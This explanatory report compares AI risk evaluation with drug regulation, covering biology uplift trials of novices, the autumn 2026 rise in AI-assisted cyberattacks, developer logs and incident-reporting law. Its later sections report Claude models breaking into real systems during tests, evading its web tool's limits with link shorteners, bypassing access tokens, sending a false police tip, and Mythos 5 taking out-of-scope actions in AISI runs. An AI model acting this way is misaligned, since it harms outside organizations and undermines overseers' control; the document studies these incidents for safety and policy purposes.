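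Past predictions of misuse are little help. OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because the company did not know what people might do with it. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi says the caution was reasonable at the time but the model turned out to be harmless. The evidence about Mythos Preview was much more specific, because the model had already broken real software. But if no disaster follows a restricted release, observers cannot tell whether the restriction prevented one or the developer overestimated the danger.

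Acting early also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Fable 5's users lost access for nearly three weeks and then returned to a model that blocked more of their harmless requests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody outside the process knows what made the model too dangerous to offer in June or safe enough to offer in July. It also dislikes FDA-style approval, but notes that the FDA has an established process and must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Cato also infers that companies refusing voluntary government tests will probably face retaliation. Fable 5 is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing its safeguards before launch.

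The complaint about standards is stronger, and it applies to the companies as well as the government. OpenAI would not publish its thresholds, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for reasons outside its formal policy. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find the technique. These are sensible questions, and the first and third resemble the FDA's questions about abuse-deterrent tablets. But scoring jailbreaks does not settle what score should lead a company or government to withdraw a model.

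METR suggests fixing the threshold before testing. Ideally, a developer would publish it and keep it the same from one model to the next, or at least show it to outside reviewers in advance. Researchers running drug trials often do something similar when they agree beforehand on results that would make them stop the trial. But AI tests may become useless before the next model arrives. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's existing tests, and the company said it had to rely more on trends and on its staff's impressions of the model. Those are much harder to turn into a fixed threshold.

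## A laboratory trial of novices using AI: what randomization can measure

Few ordinary users of an AI model will attempt a crime with it, so researchers measure uplift by asking volunteers to attempt a harmless task that requires some of the same skills. They let only some of the volunteers use AI, then compare the results. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, and it is the closest AI counterpart to a drug trial.

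### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people recruited in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

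From late June to late August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) were proxies for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, but trained the participants only in safety and in how to use AI.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network for the internet group. Four people in that group later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

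Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not, because two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together first. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before they learned who was in which group.

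### No clear effect on the whole workflow

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

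AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cut-off. The test was only for a benefit from AI, and a test for a difference in either direction would have given a P value of roughly 0.1. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

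Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell growing was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. But the people who kept attending were no longer a random selection, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

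Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided afterwards to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and they put the probability that AI helped at all at 86%.

The AI group also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. But together with the pooled estimate, it suggests that AI gave these novices a modest benefit and probably not a large one.

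### A much larger effect on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), also from February 2026, found a large benefit from using AI. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve on a computer. The team came mainly from Scale AI, which tests AI models, and SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit whose tests OpenAI had used on gpt-oss. The problems ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

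Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label that interval as an odds ratio, and also report that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. On a test of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 28% and those without it scored 5%. Experts without AI scored 22%, though they had at most 30 minutes per question.

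The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. Many participants evidently had a better answer available than the one they submitted. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

The design was looser than the laboratory trial's. Over two months, ten participants from outside science and engineering alternated in a fixed order between working with and without AI, and they answered most of the written questions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one programming task each. A few participants found exam questions posted online. These weaknesses make the exact ratio uncertain, but they seem unlikely to account for such a large gap.

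### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measured different things. In the computer study, participants could answer correctly by copying a model's answer, while in the laboratory they still had to carry out the advice by hand. People in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Judging whether cells look healthy, for example, is easier to learn from a video than from a written description.

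The main laboratory outcome also required success at three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that more of the AI group produced the virus (18% against 12%), but slightly fewer managed the DNA assembly (16% against 18%). Because most people failed at one or both of these tasks, a better chance of growing cells could not much increase the number who completed all three.

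Some participants may also have used AI badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using AI more might not have helped.

The models themselves made mistakes. SecureBio and the research organization RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with AI (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as getting their materials right because it accepted requests that included wrong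 materials alongside the right ones.

So the models performed poorly on a computer-based step in one study and well on computer-based problems in the other. A likely reason is that an exam question contains all the information needed to answer it, whereas a novice may leave something important out of a prompt without realizing it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and made several serious errors that the newer models no longer make. They expect future trials could find more uplift.

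One reading of the trial is that the need for practical skill protects the public, because no chatbot can teach manual skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells within eight weeks. But the low completion rates suggest that the full sequence is hard for a beginner.

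### Smaller trials before and since

Most earlier trials tested planning, which is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant advantage over the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI.

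The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) checked seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes another small trial, which compared two open-weight models, the company's own Beam and Kimi K3. The trial involved 20 novices and covered only planning. Reflection found no significant difference and concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. The company's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

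Twenty people are too few to support that conclusion. If four of ten people in one group pass a task and none of ten in the other do, the difference is still not statistically significant on the usual two-sided test. Testing Beam against Kimi K3 has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals, because two equally dangerous models would show no difference.

### What a control group adds

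The control group is the most useful thing to borrow from drug trials. If Active Site had tested only people with AI, it would have found that 69% of them learned to grow human cells, which might have alarmed officials. But 55% of the control group learned to do it without AI, so most of that success did not depend on AI.

Experts could not have supplied the missing figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result before it was known. They were specialists in biosecurity and virology, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

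Keeping a control group away from AI is harder than keeping patients away from an unapproved drug. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on uplift trials. One pointed out that a drug trial's control group probably cannot get the drug, while anyone with an internet connection can find a chatbot. As AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and office software, a control group without AI also becomes a less realistic measure of what people could do without the new model. Trials may need to compare a new model with both the internet without AI and the best model people already have.

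Blinded scoring transfers easily from drug trials to AI trials. It matters most when graders use judgment, as they do with written plans, because a grader who expects AI to help may mark the AI group's plans more generously. Hiding the use of AI from participants is usually impossible, so some of the measured effect may come from their expectations.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Preregistration matters because a trial like Active Site's produces many results. The researchers could truthfully have announced that AI made no difference to completing the workflow, or that it significantly improved cell growing among people who attended regularly. Because they had named their main outcome in advance, readers know which outcome the trial was designed to measure.

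After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the standard for success at producing the virus. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favor either one. Readers can check the changes against the preregistration.

Developers could also preregister tests on a model alone. Besides the danger threshold, which METR wants them to fix in advance, they could register the tasks, the token budget and the number of attempts. But the plan should not stop testers from trying new methods. An unplanned finding in a drug trial may be due to chance, but if a model breaks into a practice network by an unplanned method, that still shows it can break in.

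A trial plan also needs to state the smallest uplift that would worry the people who have to act on the result. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but they took these figures from pilot simulations, not from a judgment about danger. At the low success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is roughly a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12%.

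The main result is more informative when compared with a specific effect size. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points in favor of the internet group to about 7 points in favor of the AI group. The trial is therefore good evidence against a 15-point uplift for these novices, but it can't rule out a 5-point uplift, which would mean 50 more successes if 1,000 similar people attempted the tasks.

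The trial does not measure whether 50 more successes would be dangerous. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are guesses about an event with little precedent, but unlike a P value, they connect a trial result to the harm people care about.

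### Publishing reassuring and worrying results

Active Site published its null result. In medicine, campaigners have had to press for such results to be published, because a company has little reason to publicize a trial in which its drug failed. For an AI developer, a finding of no uplift is good news, and it may instead want to withhold a finding of large uplift. There can also be a legitimate security reason for withholding that finding.

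Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish three, for commercial or security reasons. If reassuring trials are more likely to be published, the published record will make AI look safer than it is. A public register of trials would at least let outsiders see that a result was missing.

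The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, helped pay for the Active Site trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Funders had no authority over the design, and others can check the work against the preregistration and public analysis code.

### Ordinary volunteers and unusual attackers

A randomized trial measures an average effect. That suits a drug regulator, who has to weigh the benefits and harms to everybody who will take the drug. But an official worried about biological weapons needs to know the effect on the few people who might try to make one, especially the most able and persistent.

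Suppose that one novice in 100 is unusually able, and that AI raises such a person's chance of success from 10% to 60% but does nothing for anyone else. The average uplift would be half a percentage point, far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect. A group of 77 would have about a 46% chance of containing no such person. Yet if 10,000 novices tried, AI would produce about 50 extra successes.

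Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped some participants more than others. They found no clear difference by reasoning ability or by experience with biology or AI. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The trial was also small for such comparisons.

Drug trials can also miss effects in subgroups, such as patients over 75, but researchers can recruit more of those patients. Researchers studying AI misuse cannot recruit terrorists, so, as Paskov and colleagues note, they have to use stand-ins, such as students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. Paid volunteers in a four-hour session may give up sooner than a committed attacker, though the attacker would also have to hide the work.

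Some of the people of most concern may not be novices. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. This does not establish that any of the scientists intended to build a weapon. A trial of novices cannot measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. Righetti wants researchers to start developing trials of expert teams, although experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

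The result is also limited to the tasks and models in the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse does not rule out uplift on others. Developers also released four new frontier models during the trial.

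### Checking what benchmark scores mean

Supporters of these trials reply that the alternative is to rely on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the danger. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks with eight weeks' access to OpenAI's o3 and several other leading models. Yet o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and an official who saw only that score might reasonably have expected it to turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

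When Parry and colleagues went back to 65 of their forecasters after the trial result, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size is sensible after one trial of novices, which removed a reason for alarm but did not show that the risk was negligible.

Righetti suggests using trials to check benchmarks instead of running a trial for every release. Developers would run quick tests on each new model, and researchers would run an in-depth trial about twice a year to measure how well those tests predict what people can do. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, between his estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. He sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

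The plan suits only hosted models, whose developers can still tighten the safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than the benchmarks suggested. An old trial can also become misleading. If the 2025 models failed to help novices in the laboratory partly because they gave bad advice, the gap between benchmark scores and practical results may shrink as the advice improves. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but their earlier forecast for this trial was wrong.

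## AI incident reports in autumn 2026: counting harm without a background rate

Active Site could measure how much AI helped its novices because half of them worked without it. Once a product is in general use, researchers seldom have a comparison group like this and must start from reports of harm. In autumn 2026, companies in several countries reported far more cyberattacks than usual, and officials said AI was involved in many of them. It is hard to tell from these reports how many of the attacks AI caused, though they are good evidence that attacks increased.

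### What a rate needs

To work out how often a drug causes a harm, researchers need a definition of the harm that different doctors would apply in the same way. They also need to know the background rate of that harm, and how many people took the drug and for how long.

In the APPROVe trial of rofecoxib, clotting events were nearly twice as common on the drug as on placebo, so rofecoxib probably caused about half of the events among patients taking it. Nobody could tell which patients' events it had caused, but a regulator did not need to know that to decide whether to keep the drug on sale.

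Spontaneous reports provide only a count of events, and an incomplete one, because doctors don't report most drug reactions. Drug safety monitors still have to decide which of the many drug-reaction pairs in a large database to examine more closely.

### The proportional reporting ratio

One way to choose is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares a reaction's share of the reports for one drug with its share of the reports for all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

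| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports | Liver failure's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The PRR is 3% divided by 1%, or 3, which means that liver failure makes up three times as large a share of reports for drug A as for other drugs. Drug A easily meets one common rule for flagging a combination of drug and reaction for investigation, which requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a difference too large to put down to chance.

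The method is popular because it needs neither the number of patients nor a background rate, and uses the other drugs' reports instead. For the same reason, a PRR of 3 does not mean that drug A triples the risk of liver failure. The PRR would be 3 whether the 30 reports came from 30,000 people taking the drug (one in 1,000) or three million (one in 100,000).

The ratio can also change when the risk does not. Suppose drug A also causes nausea, and doctors send in another 1,000 reports about that. Liver failure now makes up 30 of 2,000 reports, the PRR falls to 1.5, and the rule no longer flags the drug. Suppose instead that a television program about drug A prompts doctors to report 30 old cases of liver failure. The share rises to 60 of 1,030 and the PRR to 5.8. Publicity of this kind may be why statistical screening flagged rofecoxib only in the quarter when Merck withdrew it.

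People who take a drug also differ from people who do not. Heart patients take heart drugs, so reports about those drugs will include many heart attacks even if the drugs prevent more than they cause. A high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is therefore a reason to do a study with a comparison group, and a low one is only weak evidence that the drug is safe.

In principle, one could calculate a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for an AI model by comparing hacking's share of the incident reports about that model with its share of the reports about all other models. A model popular with programmers would probably score high because of who uses it. A model that often deleted files would attract so many complaints about lost work that hacking's share of its reports might look low. But the calculation requires knowing which model each report is about, and this was seldom possible with the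 reports of autumn 2026.

### The rise in attacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on defending their networks, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. In it, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used programs that security teams had built to test their own defenses. These programs direct an AI model as it searches a target for weak points and tries to exploit them, with little human help. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers combined these programs with cheap open-weight models or with access to hosted models that resellers sold illegally.

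The officials did not think this was a new kind of attack. They said the weaknesses were all known and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. As Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than a person, and they cost little to run.

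Neither account gives a figure for the rise. It was a judgment by professional incident handlers, much like the suspicions of the nurses on William McBride's ward, and it formed quickly. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that at the start of November software companies were fixing flaws in record numbers, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September.

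Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received 830 reports of unauthorized access between 1 and 16 October, compared with fewer than 200 in each month from April to June. The daily rate in that October period, about 52 reports, was at least 7.8 times as high as the rate in those earlier months, which was fewer than 6.7.

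The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for September and 1,256 for the previous fiscal year. The daily rate in October was about five times September's rate and about 15 times the previous year's. Neither baseline is wrong, but a background rate that triples depending on the period chosen is not much use for estimating causes.

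The number of reports can also differ from the number of attacks. If hackers break into one cloud provider, many of its customers may each have to file a report, and such incidents are becoming more common, according to Nippon.com. The commission counts a break-in when a company reports it, so one that began in August but was discovered and reported in October would add to October's total. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, which lowers the total.

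The number of reports is also a poor measure of the damage. From April to mid-October, the commission received 2,094 reports covering about 260 million people, many of whom it counted more than once. Six of those reports, 0.3% of the total, involved more than ten million people each, so together they account for at least 60 million of the 260 million.

### What security companies counted

Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance companies in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan about their October caseloads. Most reported large increases, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Kroll's incident responders had 72% more cases than a year earlier, and Booz Allen Hamilton's had 27% more. The Israeli firm Sygnia reported three times as many attacks. But Sophos and Huntress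 had no more incidents than in October 2025. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents, but its number of severe incidents stayed level.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because the companies measured different things. Some counted incidents, others critical cases, and others requests for help. Some compared October with October 2025, while Cisco compared it with its own average for 2026. Requests can especially overstate the number of incidents when companies are full, since a victim who tries four companies before finding one with free staff may show up as four requests but only one incident. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. These companies also sell help with break-ins, so they have some interest in reporting soaring demand, which makes the flat figures from Sophos and Huntress more believable.

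Still, the Japanese regulator, the British agency and most of the companies saw a rise at about the same time, and they did not all use the same data. It is hard to think of a reporting quirk that would affect them all, so there is little doubt that attacks became much more common, at least the less severe ones.

The recorded rise may also be partly due to how easy the attacks were to notice. The NCSC described attacks by the new tools as noisy, meaning that they probe so many parts of a network so quickly that defenders can easily spot them. Noisy attacks are more likely to end up in the statistics than careful ones. If the next generation of tools puts stealth first, which the NCSC thinks possible, reports could fall while successful break-ins rise.

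### How many attacks did AI cause?

If breaches had continued at no more than the spring rate of 6.7 a day, Japanese companies would have filed at most about 107 reports in the first 16 days of October. They filed 830, so at least 723 of them, or 87%, were above the old level. The same subtraction gave a sensible answer for rofecoxib, but here it does not by itself show that AI caused 87% of the breaches.

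Unlike APPROVe, the comparison between April and October has no randomized control group, and the two months differed in many ways besides the use of AI. Monthly reports had been climbing since July. An attack on one big supplier can produce a cluster of reports, and news of breaches prompts companies to check their own systems. These factors could make the 87% estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because hackers were already using AI in the spring, so some of the attacks subtracted as background may have involved AI. Nippon.com says only that AI is "thought" to have helped with many of the breaches.

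Even if investigators knew exactly which attackers had used AI, they would not know how many breaches it caused. Suppose attackers used AI in 600 of the 830 breaches, but 250 of those 600 victims would have been hacked in the same fortnight anyway by people using older tools. AI then caused the other 350 breaches. Suppose also that the attackers used one model, X, in 200 of those 350, and could have done the same job with a rival model in 180. Only 20 breaches then depended on X. Someone deciding whether to restrict X needs that last figure, although an official could truthfully report that AI was used in 600 breaches, or that X was used in at least 200.

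These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones. The NCSC's remark that the tools offer no new capability suggests that many of the attacks were possible without AI, but not that anyone would have carried them out. A hacker with a week to spare might attack one company by hand but can try hundreds with an AI tool. AI causes the extra break-ins even though each one uses an old technique.

Tracing an attack to a model is harder still. A doctor can ask a patient which tablets she takes, but a hacked company usually has only the traffic that reached its network and any files the attacker left behind. Analysts used to identify hacking groups partly by their preferred software, but some told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new software for each victim. Investigators can sometimes see the instructions a hacker gave the model. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described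 an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the instructions were very basic, yet the model found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries within 90 minutes. This is convincing evidence about one attack, but such cases are unlikely to be typical.

### The developer's own logs

The developer of a hosted model can know far more about how it is used than a drug company can know about its drug. Merck did not know on which days a patient took rofecoxib or what happened afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on servers where they can record each user request, model reply and action, so in principle they can count every use.

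Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what Claude did on real websites while staff were testing it or using it at work. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, sent a sensitive form that it should not have, and got around a fee or an access token to reach restricted data. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. It stopped giving models live web access in its internal tests, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

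In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Their complaint was reasonable, but the case also shows an advantage of logs. The police were unlikely to report the tip as an AI incident because it looked like ordinary spam to them, and only the developer had a record of what had submitted it.

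Test records are useful only if someone searches them. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 hacking tests and found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been on its servers for about three months.

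Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant records overlooked a batch of tests that had internet access too. The company found the break-in in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The broad search therefore required reviewing 2.3 million flagged transcripts for every incident found.

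### Choosing what to divide by

A developer with a log can calculate a rate, but it has to decide which uses to count. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, though, and in many the model could not have reached a real system. Including them lowers the rate, just as counting people who never took the drug would lower the rate of side effects in a drug trial. The original search covered only hacking tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in roughly 141,000 tests, or one in 47,000.

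A separate set of tests by AISI produced a rate thousands of times higher. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately turned on and the usual hacking safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

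These rates do not contradict one another. AISI tested one model on one exercise and counted actions outside the scope of the test, a broader category than break-ins. Its figure is a good estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in that exercise, but not of how often customers have problems, since few of them ask for a break-in with the safeguards off. One in 120 million is a poor estimate of both. A developer that published only the smallest figure would mislead almost everyone, even though the figure is accurate.

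All of these are records of tests and internal use. Customers' conversations also raise privacy problems. Developers have agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, and people may not want a company searching the rest for signs of crime.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known rates from users' conversations concern mental health. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

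No spontaneous reporting system could have produced OpenAI's figures. A person losing touch with reality is unlikely to report it, and relatives may not know that a chatbot is involved. OpenAI had a count of events and knew how many people were using the product that week.

The estimate that 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thoughts had no background rate to compare it with. People had suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and some now tell a chatbot about them. The 1.2 million could include people ChatGPT had made worse, people it had helped, and people it had not affected. OpenAI pointed out that mental distress exists in every society and that a large user base will include some of it. Newspapers could easily report the estimate as a count of people ChatGPT had harmed. OpenAI's critics could be wrong to read it that way, and the company would be just as wrong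 to treat every case as background.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. If 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds all 700 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag about 999 people by mistake. More than half of its alarms will be false, and the estimated share will be 0.17% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI warned that conversations showing these signs are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

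A developer could get part of the missing comparison by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a model and counting signs of distress in both groups. This would be a randomized trial with millions of participants, and it would cost far less than APPROVe. It would show whether one version is worse than the other, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot, because everyone in the trial would have one.

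### Attackers outside the logs

Developers of open-weight models have no such record to search, and some of the hackers the NCSC described were using these models. CrowdStrike's Loui said that even older Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, had become effective hacking tools when combined with the right software.

The illegal resellers that the NCSC mentioned cause a different gap. Hosted models still run on the developer's servers, so the requests appear in its logs, but under the reseller's accounts and mixed with requests from the reseller's other customers. The developer may see an attack on a company but be unable to identify the attacker. If it closes the account, the reseller can open another.

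Logs are most complete for ordinary customers who mean no harm, so they are very useful for studying a model's propensities, such as Claude's habit of working around restrictions, and for studying distress among ChatGPT's users. They are much less useful for studying deliberate misuse, because a careful criminal can choose a model whose use isn't logged.

### A reporting system for AI

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a government system for collecting reports of harm from AI, modeled on those for drugs, aircraft and other products. They argue that many risks depend on how people use a model and appear only after release, so earlier tests will miss them. Developers also know much more than regulators about what goes wrong, and without a common record, officials cannot easily separate speculative dangers from real ones.

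They suggest that companies be required to report a short list of severe, narrowly defined events, while reports of less serious harm stay voluntary, at least at first. Their reason is that companies required by law to report anything that might count as harm would either hold back or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports. Anthropic's sifting exercise, which yielded four incidents from 9.2 million flags, suggests that the worry about poor reports is justified.

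A law setting up an AI incident reporting system would have to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who must send it and by when, who may see it, and what penalties or protections apply. For AI-assisted hacking, the hardest of these to decide is who must report. The victim knows about the damage but usually doesn't know which model was used. The developer of a hosted model may have a record of the commands but not know whether the attack worked. With drugs, one doctor often sees both the prescription and the illness. An AI regulator would need to match victims' reports with developers' logs, for example by comparing times and network addresses, and could not do this when the attacker used an open-weight model.

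The voluntary tier would also share the weakness of spontaneous drug reports. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that the system will work only if reporting is in people's interest. A developer that searches hard and reports every incident will look worse than one that doesn't search. Anthropic's disclosures brought it a month of bad headlines, while a company that kept quiet about similar behavior had none. Exempting companies from some penalties if they report promptly would help, but it could do little about bad publicity.

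### The duties in California and the EU

Parts of the mandatory tier already exist in law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public can also send reports.

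The law's definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, if this kills or injures someone. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

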